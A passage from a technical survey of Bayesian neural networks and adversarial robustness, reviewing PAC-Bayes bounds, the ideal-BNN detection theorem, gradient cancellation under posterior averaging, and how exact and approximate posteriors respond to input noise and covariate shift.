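This reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the channel always returns the worst perturbation and the weights have a single value. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on a clean image and 0.40 after the worst attack. If the channel attacks one image in ten, the average probability is 0.895, so the rare attack has little influence on the posterior.

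In practice, Arce and colleagues fit a variational posterior by averaging the logarithm of the probability, which gives a lower bound on the exact objective. With this bound, the loss in the example is 0.138 instead of 0.111.

The averaged probabilities sum to 1 over the labels only if the channel does not depend on the true label. Standard gradient attacks use the true label, so a channel built from such an attack meets this condition only if the attack uses the model's prediction instead.

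The reactive defence does not change training and instead tries to infer the clean input from the corrupted one. In its simplest form, it treats the training images as candidates and weights the prediction for each image by how likely that image was to produce $x'$ through the channel. An online version also gives more weight to sampled networks that explain $x'$ well. Randomised smoothing is a special case of the reactive defence with a simple noise channel.

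Arce and colleagues tested these defences on MNIST with attacks of L2 size 2. In the table, the attack is projected gradient descent with 50 steps, and "log loss" is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when a model is confidently wrong.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean log loss | Log loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| adversarial training, one-step attack | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
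| one-step attack plus noise, half clean images | 96% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| learned channel, half clean images | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| reactive, online | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The reactive defence kept the highest accuracy under this attack but had a high log loss even on clean images. It also has to store the training set and evaluate the channel's probabilities, which have no closed form for many attacks. The proactive defences did better on clean data and in a test that discarded the half of the inputs with the highest predictive entropy. The adversarial training baseline used a one-step attack, so the results do not show that a random channel beats training on stronger attacks.

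On a wine-quality regression task, the same attack raised the undefended network's typical prediction error from 0.75 to 15.19. With the learned channel, the error was 0.79 on clean inputs and 0.90 under attack.

The framework does not include an error bound, but PAC-Bayes can be used to derive one. The loss $1-p_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x,w)$ lies between 0 and 1 and, if the channel is fixed in advance, depends only on the weights and one example. The bound covers the average error under the assumed channel, but an adversary with a different strategy may cause more errors.

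### Matching the information gain

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, put epistemic uncertainty into the training objective. Their information gain is the mutual information between the label and the weights. They train on attacked images and add the penalty

$$\lambda\,\big|I(y;w\mid x)-I(y;w\mid x+\delta)\big|,$$

which pushes the uncertainty on a clean image and on its attacked copy towards the same value. Instead of a mean-field posterior, they train several networks in parallel and add a repulsive force that keeps their weights different.

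Doan and colleagues claim to prove that minimising this objective lets the adversarial risk approach the ordinary training risk. Their major assumption, which they call mild, is that the distributions of clean and attacked data are sufficiently close. Whether it is mild depends on how distance is measured. If closeness means a small total variation distance, the assumption alone implies that every classifier has nearly the same error on both distributions. A network can have 5 percent error on clean data and 100 percent under attack only if that distance is at least 0.95. If closeness only means that each image moves a short way, the assumption is mild, but a steep network can still classify the moved image differently.

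Equal information gain alone cannot close this gap. Identical networks have zero mutual information at every input. The penalty is therefore zero even if the attack flips their label, and only the loss on attacked images discourages such a flip.

The reported gain in robustness is up to 20 percent over adversarial training and an earlier adversarially trained BNN, on the image sets CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The attack was projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 0.035, about 9 of the 255 brightness steps. It followed the average gradient of the networks' individual losses, whereas Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction. The 20 percent figure also combines the effects of the penalty and the more varied posterior.

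### Correlations between weights

PAC-Bayes can also produce bounds for an ordinary network with fixed weights. The proof adds random noise to the weights and requires the outputs to stay nearly the same, much as in arguments about flat minima. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, allow this noise to be correlated. Let $B$ be the largest input length, $t$ a margin by which the correct score must win under attack, and $R_l$ the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$. For L2 perturbations and $L$ layers, the worst-case error is at most the worst-case margin error on the training set plus

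$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,\Phi-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln\frac{Ln}{\gamma}}{t^2n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ grows with the norms of the weight matrices and with the correlations between their rows and columns. The unspecified constant in $O(\cdot)$ means that the formula cannot certify a numerical error rate.

The determinant of a correlation matrix is 1 for independent weights and smaller otherwise. For two weights with a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.19, which adds 1.66 to the numerator. Correlation also raises $\Phi$, so independent noise gives the smallest bound. But the noise is part of the proof, not the network, so one can choose independent noise for any trained network. The theorem therefore does not show that reducing a network's own weight correlations makes it more robust.

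Jin and colleagues nevertheless use the formula to motivate a penalty. They estimate the correlations from a Gaussian approximation to the posterior and penalise an estimate based on the activations entering the last layer. In this table of CIFAR-10 results, the attack limit is 8/255 in L∞, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks. The gap is the accuracy on training images minus the accuracy on test images, both under the 20-step attack.

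| Strength of penalty | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 52.8% | 47.1% | 9.6 points |
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 53.8% | 48.5% | 8.2 points |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 55.1% | 48.3% | 6.4 points |
| 0.3 | 82.9% | 54.2% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |

The penalty, which was derived from a generalisation bound, narrowed the gap as hoped. The gain in robustness was smaller and depended on the strength. At 0.3, accuracy rose under the 20-step attack but fell under AutoAttack. When Jin and colleagues added the penalty to one of the strongest existing training methods on a larger network, accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, from 56.2 to 55.9 percent. The penalty lengthened training by about a fifth.

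### What the KL term says about uncertainty

The KL term measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and it has one value for the whole model. In the earlier linear model with a standard normal prior, increasing the slope from 2 to 20 raises the KL divergence from 3.8 to 202 but leaves the predictive variance at every input unchanged. However, if a prior learned from separate data is centred on the posterior mean, the divergence is 1.8 for both slopes. A small KL term therefore does not imply low sensitivity, and the bound must rely on the worst-case training error to account for robustness.

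Narrowing a posterior usually lowers epistemic uncertainty, but once the posterior is narrower than the prior, narrowing it further raises the KL term. A more confident model can therefore have a weaker bound.

The bound also gives no guarantee for any single prediction. In the worked example, a training image that every sampled network gets wrong adds only 1/60,000 to the training error. Selecting inputs with low uncertainty helps little, because all the errors might be among them. If half of all inputs have low uncertainty and the overall bound is 0.30, the error rate among that half could still be as high as 0.60.

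Once a model is trained, held-out data usually gives a tighter bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the error rate on 10,000 held-out images understates the true rate by more than 1.2 percentage points is at most 5 percent, regardless of the KL divergence. The same test can also measure the rate of detection failures, where an attack causes a wrong label without raising the uncertainty above the threshold. The basic PAC-Bayes bound does not cover these failures because the uncertainty depends on all of $q$ rather than on one sampled network. However, a held-out test only measures failures that its attack finds, so a stronger attack could reveal more.

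## Judging theorems about ideal Bayesian networks

Certificates and error bounds describe particular trained networks. Other theorems describe an ideal BNN, one with exact inference and a perfect fit or unlimited width. The detection claim is one such theorem. Another is that averaging over the posterior removes the slope of the prediction in directions in which the training data do not vary. Neither theorem gives a radius within which a real network is safe, and both depend on premises that are hard to check.

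### The premises of the ideal-network theorem

Gal and Smith consider a binary classifier whose output $p$ is the posterior predictive mean, the averaged probability of class 1. They call a prediction confident if $p>1-\epsilon$ or $p<\epsilon$, and suggest $\epsilon=0.1$. Their adversarial examples include pairs of nearby inputs with different confident labels, and "garbage" images, which lie far from the training data but still receive a confident prediction.

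The theorem has four premises:

- Every sampled network fits the training data perfectly, with output 1 on class 1 and output 0 on class 0. No training input may therefore carry both labels.
- The network has the right invariances, so its output stays the same under every transformation that leaves the true label probabilities unchanged.
- The output $p$ is a continuous function of the input.
- The mutual information between the label and the weights exceeds $H(\epsilon)$ everywhere outside small balls around the training points. Within each ball, $p$ stays less than $\epsilon$ away from the training label.

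The invariances keep the theorem from being trivial. A model that rejects everything except exact copies of its training images has no adversarial examples, but it is useless. Gal and Smith give the example of two concentric spheres, one for each class. A network that is invariant to rotation and fits one point on each sphere also fits every other point on them. The proof therefore treats all transformed copies of a training input as training inputs. Without this invariance, a BNN could still avoid adversarial examples on the spheres, but it would reject most valid inputs.

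### The proof and what it assumes

The proof is short. At a training input of class 1, every sampled network outputs 1, so $p=1$. By continuity, $p$ stays above $1-\epsilon$ in some ball around that input, and no perturbation within the ball changes the label. The same reasoning applies to class 0. Outside all the balls, the mutual information is above $H(\epsilon)$. It cannot exceed the total entropy, so

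$$H(p)\ge I(y;w\mid x)>H(\epsilon).$$

The entropy of a two-class prediction increases as $p$ approaches one half, so $\epsilon<p<1-\epsilon$ and the prediction is not confident. Every confident prediction therefore lies inside a ball and agrees with the training label at the ball's centre.

To compare this with the detection claim, we can set the threshold $\tau$ to $H(\epsilon)$, which is 0.469 bits for $\epsilon=0.1$. Outside the balls, the uncertainty exceeds $\tau$ because the last premise requires it. Inside the balls, continuity and the perfect fit make the label correct, and a single network with fixed weights can have both properties. Only the last premise needs a posterior, and the proof gives no reason why Bayesian inference should make the mutual information rise as quickly as that premise requires.

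Continuity also gives no lower limit on the balls' radius, so a radius of $10^{-9}$ satisfies the theorem as well as a radius of 1.

Taken literally, the last premise contradicts continuity. At the edge of the balls, $p$ is still within $\epsilon$ of a training label, so the mutual information is at most $H(\epsilon)$. But the edge does not belong to the balls, so the premise requires the mutual information there to exceed $H(\epsilon)$. No continuous model with training data from both classes can meet both conditions.

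Two separate thresholds, which the paper does not use, repair the theorem. The first defines the balls as regions where the correct label has a probability above 0.8. The second requires mutual information above $H(0.1)$, or 0.469 bits, outside the balls. Total entropy at the edge of a ball can reach $H(0.2)$, or 0.722 bits, which leaves room for the required mutual information. Any prediction with more than 90 percent confidence then lies inside a ball and is correct.

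Gal and Smith say that they do not prove that an ideal BNN exists. They add that the definition cannot hold for every architecture, because in some models uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, object that the conditions are hard to check in practice, because one would have to verify that the network is invariant under all the symmetries of the data, and nobody has a list of those symmetries for photographs.

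### The Lipschitz conjecture

The last premise requires uncertainty to rise quickly in a region where the prediction changes slowly. This led Gal and Smith to conjecture that a BNN's Lipschitz constant and its uncertainty are related, but they did not specify the form of the relation.

The proof implies that if the mutual information exceeds $H(\epsilon)$ at a distance $r$ from a training input, the averaged probability of the correct label must have fallen from 1 to below $1-\epsilon$ over that distance. The Lipschitz constant of $p$ is then greater than $\epsilon/r$, which is 2 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and $r=0.05$. A network that flags inputs very close to its training data must therefore have a steep averaged prediction, which works against the stability claim.

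The opposite relation, that low uncertainty implies a small Lipschitz constant, would be far more useful for proving stability, but the earlier linear model showed that it cannot hold without a further assumption.

### The experiment with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Gal and Smith used artificial digits with a known probability density to test how closely HMC approximates their ideal network. They trained a variational autoencoder with a two-dimensional code on MNIST, placed small Gaussians around the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4, and decoded 5,000 samples from the resulting mixture. When they attacked a network with fixed weights, the density of the images fell as the images became adversarial. The mutual information of the HMC network was higher where the density was lower, as the theory requires.

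They then attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method, which accumulates gradients over many steps. Random noise of the same magnitude served as a control. An attempt succeeded if it changed the label.

| Network and perturbation limit | Attack success | Noise success | Entropy under attack | Entropy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Fixed weights, 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
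| HMC, 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Fixed weights, 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At the larger limit, the network with fixed weights was almost always wrong and almost completely confident, whereas the entropy of the HMC network rose. This fits the detection claim. But random noise changed the HMC network's label in 23 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for the fixed-weight network.

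The low attack success is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack drew a new network at every step, so it followed the gradient of one sampled network rather than that of the averaged prediction. Däubener and Fischer found that attacks on stochastic networks become stronger when they use more draws. The digits also include ambiguous images, which violates the first premise, so the tested model resembles the ideal but does not meet its definition.

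The same paper shows how the last premise fails for Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes less compute. Dropout's uncertainty had "holes", regions far from the data where its mutual information was zero but that of HMC was not. Gal and Smith searched a grid of codes for these holes and decoded them into garbage images. In a test with 15 images, 76 percent received a confident prediction, compared with 60 percent for a gradient attack.

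Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, mutual information was higher for an attacked image than for a clean one 63 percent of the time with one dropout network and 77 percent with five. Guessing would give 50 percent. Gal and Smith conclude that the main difficulty is approximate inference, which does not raise uncertainty fast enough.

### Slopes that cancel in the posterior average

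Carbone and colleagues instead use the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set of inputs on which the data lie. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, for example, all the data lie where that pixel is zero, and the training set contains no information about how the output should respond to any other value of that pixel.

The argument starts with a network that has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. Moving along the manifold does not change the loss, so the loss gradient has no component along it. If the data fill the whole input space around $x$, every direction lies along the manifold, so the gradient is zero. Gradient-based attacks on a perfectly trained network are therefore possible only where the data have fewer dimensions than the input, though this condition alone does not make the network vulnerable.

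Suppose that one network's output has slope $v$ off the manifold at $x$. Adding a function that is zero on the manifold and has slope $-2v$ at $x$ reverses the slope without affecting the fit. A sufficiently wide network can represent the sum, so every such network has a counterpart with the same predictions on the data and the opposite slope. Carbone and colleagues argue that, under an uninformative prior, networks that fit equally well receive equal posterior weight. The opposite gradients then cancel in the average, which leaves no gradient for gradient-based attacks to use.

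The last step has a gap. Suppose 90 percent of the posterior probability is on networks with slope 1 and 10 percent is on networks with slope −1. Every network has a counterpart with the opposite slope, but the average slope is 0.8. A flat prior over weights does not rule this out, because many weight settings can represent the same function, and more settings may give one slope than the other.

The same six researchers addressed the gap in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022). They state that the sets of networks with opposite slopes must have equal probability. They also describe the cancellation as a conjecture, although the 2020 paper presents it as a theorem, and they prove it under narrower conditions.

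| | Carbone and colleagues | Bortolussi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Width | unlimited | unlimited |
| Training data | unlimited, with zero loss on the manifold | any amount, with no need for zero loss |
| Manifold | smooth almost everywhere | a linear subspace |
| Prior | uninformative | independent Gaussians with mean zero |
| Inference | exact posterior | exact posterior |
| Cancellation | argued from pairs of opposite networks | proved from the posterior mean |
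| What vanishes | the expected loss gradient | the expected output gradient off the manifold |

The proofs in both papers also require differentiable networks, or a convention for the slope of a ReLU at zero. The later proof further assumes that the network converges to its infinite-width limit and that taking the gradient is a bounded operation, so that the average gradient converges too.

### The proof for a linear manifold

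With suitably scaled Gaussian priors, an infinitely wide BNN becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $K(x,x')$ is the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is

$$\bar f(x)=\sum_i a_iK(x,x_i),\qquad a=(K_X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,$$

where $K_X$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. Only the factors $K(x,x_i)$ depend on $x$.

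For a fully connected network, these factors depend on $x$ only through the products $x\cdot x$ and $x\cdot x_i$. Let $v$ be a direction orthogonal to the subspace. Moving $x$ along $v$ changes the products at the rates $2v\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x_i$. Both rates are zero because $x$ and $x_i$ lie in the subspace, so $\bar f$ has zero slope along $v$.

In classification, the network converts a score to a probability. The posterior mean of that score has the same form with different coefficients, so its slope along $v$ is also zero. Bortolussi and colleagues also cover convolutional networks and kernels that depend on differences between inputs.

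For a fully connected network, a simpler argument works without assuming infinite width. The first-layer weight matrix can be split into a part that acts on the subspace and a part that acts on the orthogonal directions. If the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance, the two parts are independent. Training inputs have no orthogonal component, so the orthogonal part keeps its zero-mean prior. The slope of a sampled network along $v$ is a sum of weights from the orthogonal part, each multiplied by a factor that depends only on the other weights. The average slope, if it exists, is therefore zero at any width.

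The argument also applies to an ensemble of ordinary networks that start from independent Gaussian weights of equal variance and learn by plain gradient descent. Training on inputs in the subspace never changes the weight components orthogonal to it, so the networks' slopes in those directions also cancel on average. Carbone and colleagues doubt that the posterior is the only ensemble with this property, but they expect that resampling the training data will not work, because it varies the networks along the manifold and not across it. This objection holds if all the networks share the same initial weights, but not if each starts from its own random weights.

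Bortolussi and colleagues checked the cancellation on data along the line $x_1=x_2$ in a plane. With 512 hidden units and $\sigma=0.4$, the average slope across the line was 0.013 for HMC and 0.123 for an ordinary network. With 16 units, the slopes were 0.056 and 0.434. They attribute the smaller slopes at 512 units to the greater width. But if the first-layer priors had equal variances, the exact posterior average is zero at both widths, and the remaining HMC slope comes from imperfect sampling.

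The proof fails when the manifold is curved. Suppose the inputs lie on the parabola $x_2=x_1^2$ and the correct output is $x_1^2$. Given enough data, a Bayesian linear model $f=w\cdot x$, whose kernel satisfies the theorem's conditions, will learn weights close to $(0,1)$. The parabola is horizontal at the origin, so the vertical direction points off the manifold, and the posterior mean has a slope of almost 1 in that direction. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation when only nearby training points influence a prediction, since a smooth manifold is almost flat at short range. They do not prove this or bound the error.

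### Why a zero gradient does not certify a ball

Suppose an input $u$ is always zero in training, the output is $f=wu$, and the correct output is 0. The data contain no information about $w$, so with a standard normal prior the posterior is also $N(0,1)$. The expected gradient at $u=0$ is $\mathbb{E}[w]=0$. But at a displacement $t$, the expected squared loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[(wt)^2]=t^2,$$

which is 4 at $t=2$. The vanishing gradient at $u=0$ therefore gives no guarantee for a ball around it. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that their theorem does not make the variance of the gradient vanish. Here that variance is 1, and it causes the entire loss.

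How much this matters depends on the predictor. The posterior predictive mean is 0 at every $t$, so it is perfectly robust. But if a device draws one network and keeps it, its output at $t=2$ is off by more than 2 in 32 percent of draws.

In a nonlinear network, noise in unused directions can also make the posterior-averaged prediction fail. Let the score be $f=1+wu-(wu)^2$, where a positive score indicates the correct class. A sampled network has slope $w$ at $u=0$, so the average slope is again zero. But the average score at $u=t$ is $1-t^2$, so the label changes once $t$ exceeds 1. If the same hidden unit sums 100 unused inputs with independent weights, changing each input by slightly more than 0.1 is enough to change the label.

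A guarantee for a ball also requires a limit on the curvature. If $\bar f$ has zero gradient at $x$ and its second derivative in every direction stays below $M$ in absolute value, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $M\varepsilon^2/2$. Neither paper bounds $M$. In the experiment with the line, the slope of the Gaussian process was zero on the line for both $\sigma=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.4$, but away from the line it depended strongly on $\sigma$.

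The loss gradient is an even weaker indicator. A differentiable loss that is never negative is at a minimum wherever it is zero, so its gradient is also zero there. Each perfectly fitted network therefore satisfies the conclusion of the 2020 theorem without any averaging. Suppose a network outputs $y+100u$ when the correct output is $y$. Its squared loss is $10{,}000u^2$, which has zero gradient at $u=0$ but a gradient of 200 at $u=0.01$. An attack that starts from a random nearby point can easily find the direction that increases the loss fastest.

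### Which loss the attacker should follow

Carbone and colleagues define a gradient attack on a BNN by averaging the loss gradients of the sampled networks, which gives the gradient of the expected loss. A system that averages its predictions has a different loss. For squared error, the two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}_q[(f-y)^2]=(\bar f-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}_q(f).$$

An attack on the expected loss can therefore raise that loss by increasing the disagreement between networks without changing the averaged prediction. In the one-weight example, the attack can raise the loss only in this way.

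In classification, the two gradients can point in opposite directions. Suppose two equally likely networks give the correct label the following probabilities as $u$ changes.

| Input change | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u=-0.05$ | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.515 |
| $u=0$ | 0.960 | 0.050 | 0.505 |
| $u=0.05$ | 0.935 | 0.055 | 0.495 |

The slopes are −0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. With the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct label, the loss gradients are 0.52 and −2, and their average is −0.74. An attacker who follows this average lowers $u$ and makes the system more likely to be right. The gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction is $0.2/0.505\approx0.40$, and an attacker who follows it raises $u$ and changes the predicted label. We could therefore infer little about such a system from a vanishing expected loss gradient, even if the gradient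 vanished over a whole region.

The later theorem avoids part of this problem because it concerns the slope of $\bar f$ itself. In regression, it therefore applies to the loss of the averaged prediction at points in the subspace. It does not directly cover the expected loss, because each network's loss gradient is its output gradient times a factor that varies between networks. For fully connected networks and a linear subspace, the elementary argument extends the result to the expected loss, because this factor is independent of the orthogonal weights.

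### How far the theorems reach

Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that the limit in their theorem never occurs in practice and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to it. Both papers warn that small gradients are not enough for robustness, because the fast gradient sign method still takes a full step along a tiny component if its sign is meaningful. Bortolussi and colleagues add that the theory covers only gradient-based attacks and assumes the true posterior, so it gives no guarantee for a variational one.

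The theorem also does not establish how robustness varies with the reported uncertainty. In the 2020 paper's limit, all sampled networks agree everywhere on the manifold, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero at every clean input. Carbone and colleagues therefore say that uncertainty at individual inputs does not appear relevant in this limit, though it might indicate robustness when data are finite. Their results, like those of Bortolussi and colleagues, instead support a version of the averaging claim that applies to infinitesimal perturbations off the manifold.

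Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they say it does not seem to support the robustness reported in the accompanying experiments. They could not replicate that robustness after correcting errors in the code.

The journal version of *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) words one claim in its abstract more cautiously than the 2022 version. The 2022 abstract says that the average gradient can vanish even when every sampled network is vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, while the journal abstract says only that the sampled networks' gradients do not vanish. The new wording is closer to what the proof establishes, since a nonzero gradient does not by itself make a network vulnerable. The journal abstract still reports that BNNs showed robustness to both gradient-based and gradient-free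 attacks in experiments.

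## Checking how real and approximate posteriors respond to noise

The slopes of sampled networks can cancel in directions where the training data do not vary, but this protects the averaged prediction only against very small perturbations. Larger noise in the same directions can make an exact posterior less robust than an ordinary network. Approximate posteriors often avoid this problem because they are too narrow in those directions, but their uncertainty then barely rises when an input moves away from the training data.

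### Weights that the data never constrain

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, studied test inputs that follow a different distribution from the training inputs. Their simplest case is again an input that is zero in every training example, such as a black corner pixel. The likelihood does not depend on a first-layer weight $w_k$ on that input. If the prior makes $w_k$ independent of all the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

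$$p(w\mid D)=p(w_k)\,p(w_{\text{rest}}\mid D).$$

The weight $w_k$ keeps its prior distribution no matter how many examples the network is trained on. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single weight setting with the highest posterior density, instead sets $w_k$ to the peak of the prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior.

The second proposition covers linear dependence. Suppose every training input satisfies $c\cdot x=c_0$, scaled so that $\|c\|^2+c_0^2=1$, and the first-layer weights and biases have independent $N(0,\alpha^2)$ priors that are also independent of the later layers. Then for a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the combination $c\cdot w-c_0b$ keeps its prior distribution $N(0,\alpha^2)$ in the posterior, while the MAP estimate sets it to zero. The proof rotates the coordinates so that the dependence becomes an input that is always zero. For example, if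 two pixels are always equal, the data do not constrain the difference between their weights. The same result applies to a convolutional layer when the dependence holds in every image patch of the filter's size.

Suppose 100 inputs are zero throughout training, the prior variance is 1, and each input receives test noise with standard deviation 0.5. The product of each input's noise and its random weight has variance 0.25, so the 100 products add noise with variance 25, or standard deviation 5, to every first-layer unit. If a point estimate sets these weights to zero, the noise has no effect. With a prior variance of 1/100, which Izmailov and colleagues used for their Gaussian prior on MNIST, the added standard deviation is 0.5.

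In a linear model, these random contributions cancel in the mean prediction, as they did with one unused input, and the higher variance correctly indicates greater uncertainty. A ReLU does not preserve the mean. If a unit has the value 1 and the perturbation adds a term with standard deviation 5 across sampled networks, the unit's average output rises to 2.53. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it rises only to 1.004.

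The proof that the averaged prediction changes assumes ReLU-like activations, bounded weights outside the unused input, and random contributions that do not average out in the later layers. It shows that, for a large enough perturbation, the class predicted by almost every sampled network depends only on the random weights. The proof does not cover Gaussian priors, which are unbounded, but the mechanism is the same.

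### What happens to corrupted images

In the earlier HMC study by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, a Bayesian average over HMC samples beat a MAP estimate by more than five points on clean CIFAR-10 images. At the strongest level of pixelation, however, the HMC average was 44 percent accurate, compared with 69 percent for the MAP estimate. The 2021 follow-up set out to explain these results.

Izmailov and colleagues tested their explanation on fully connected MNIST networks. They projected the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training images, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the components with the least variation, the spread of the HMC weights almost exactly matched the prior, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 components with the least variation worsened the performance of the HMC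 network but not the MAP network. Noise along the 50 components with the most variation affected both about equally. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because if the HMC network were more sensitive to noise in general, it would have done worse than the MAP network in both tests.

Very small training sets leave many directions unconstrained, so they should cause the same problem. With 50 training digits, the HMC network reached 53.4 percent accuracy and the MAP network 66.4 percent. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90 percent.

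### Priors that ignore unused directions

As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a first-layer prior with covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior variance is only $\epsilon$ along any direction in which the inputs do not vary. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the 100 unused inputs from the example add a standard deviation of 0.05 to each unit instead of 5.

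For a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 percent, and under impulse noise from 90.7 to 96.5 percent. It barely helped with fog or increased brightness. Those corruptions shift the average pixel value, which shifts a filter's output by that amount times the sum of its weights. A second prior that keeps this sum small greatly improved accuracy under both fog and increased brightness, but did not help with Gaussian noise.

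The covariance prior can also lower accuracy when a misleading feature varies a lot in training. In one experiment, ten pixels encoded the correct label in the training images but not in the test images. The prior allowed large weights on those pixels, and a fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8 to 87.0 percent.

Shrinking the unused weights also removes their contribution to the epistemic uncertainty. With this prior, noise in an unused direction does not affect the network's predictions, which supports a stability claim, but the uncertainty gives little warning when an input lies outside the training data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead uses a prior that adapts to new inputs, which is meant to raise the uncertainty when a feature that was fixed in training varies. Fitting the model requires inputs from shifted distributions as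 well as the training data.

### Why approximate posteriors can be more robust

Deep ensembles average several MAP estimates, so weight decay pulls their unused weights towards zero. Without it, these weights stay at their initial values. Izmailov and colleagues found that single networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust if their initial weights were small, but larger initial weights reduced robustness to most corruptions. Monte Carlo dropout also starts near a MAP estimate, and dropping units at random does not enlarge the unused weights.

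In variational inference, a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can reproduce the prior along any unused direction, so it shares the weakness of the exact posterior. A mean-field Gaussian can reproduce the prior only along unused directions that belong to a single input, such as a pixel that is always black. The table gives accuracies for fully connected networks on MNIST.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
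|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The mean-field network was much less sensitive to Gaussian noise than the HMC network, though still worse than the MAP network.

A linear model with two inputs shows what the mean-field posterior gives up in exchange. Suppose the inputs are always equal in training, the prior is standard normal, and the posterior has the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance)

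$$\begin{pmatrix}100&99\\99&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

For an input of length 1 along the data direction $(1,1)$, the exact predictive variance is $1/199\approx0.005$. For an input of length 1 along the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)$, it is 1, the same as under the prior. The best mean-field Gaussian sets each weight's variance to the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of the exact posterior's precision matrix, so its predictive variance is 0.01 for inputs of length 1 in every direction. If a perturbation of length 1 moves the first input perpendicular to the data direction, the exact variance rises from 0.005 to 1.005, but the mean-field variance rises only from 0.01 to 0.02.

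*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression with known noise and a prior of equal variance in every direction. The mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one when averaged over the training inputs, and at most as large when averaged over inputs pointing in all directions equally. The ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact one averages exactly 1 over the principal directions of the posterior, and in the example the ratios are 1.99 and 0.01.

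In high dimensions, this constraint can cause very large errors. With 1,000 equal inputs instead of two, and a data direction along which the exact posterior reduces the variance from 1 to 0.01, the mean-field variance along that direction is still 0.91. In the two-input model, the mean-field variance is twice the exact variance along the data direction and one hundredth of it perpendicular to the data, so rescaling the whole posterior cannot correct both errors.

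### Missing uncertainty between clusters

Some errors are unavoidable because no member of the variational family has the right shape. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove this for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If all weights are independent Gaussians, and $r$ lies on the line segment between $p$ and $q$, then

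$$\mathrm{Var}f(r)\le\mathrm{Var}f(p)+\mathrm{Var}f(q)$$

in either of two cases. In the first, the segment passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both endpoints. In the second, the segment is parallel to one input axis and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and $r$ is closer to the plane than both endpoints. Under Monte Carlo dropout, if the inputs themselves are never dropped, the variance is a convex function of the input. On any segment, it is therefore at most the larger of the variances at the two ends.

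The dropout proof takes one line. Let $a_i$ be the value of hidden unit $i$ before the ReLU, $v_i$ its output weight and $b$ the output bias. For fixed first-layer weights and independent output weights,

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(v_i)\max(0,a_i)^2+\mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Each $a_i$ is linear in the input, so each squared term is convex, and so is their sum. The formula also implies that dropout can be falsely confident far from the data, because the only remaining variance is that of the output bias wherever every hidden unit is off. This may not be the cause of the "holes" in dropout's uncertainty that Gal and Smith found.

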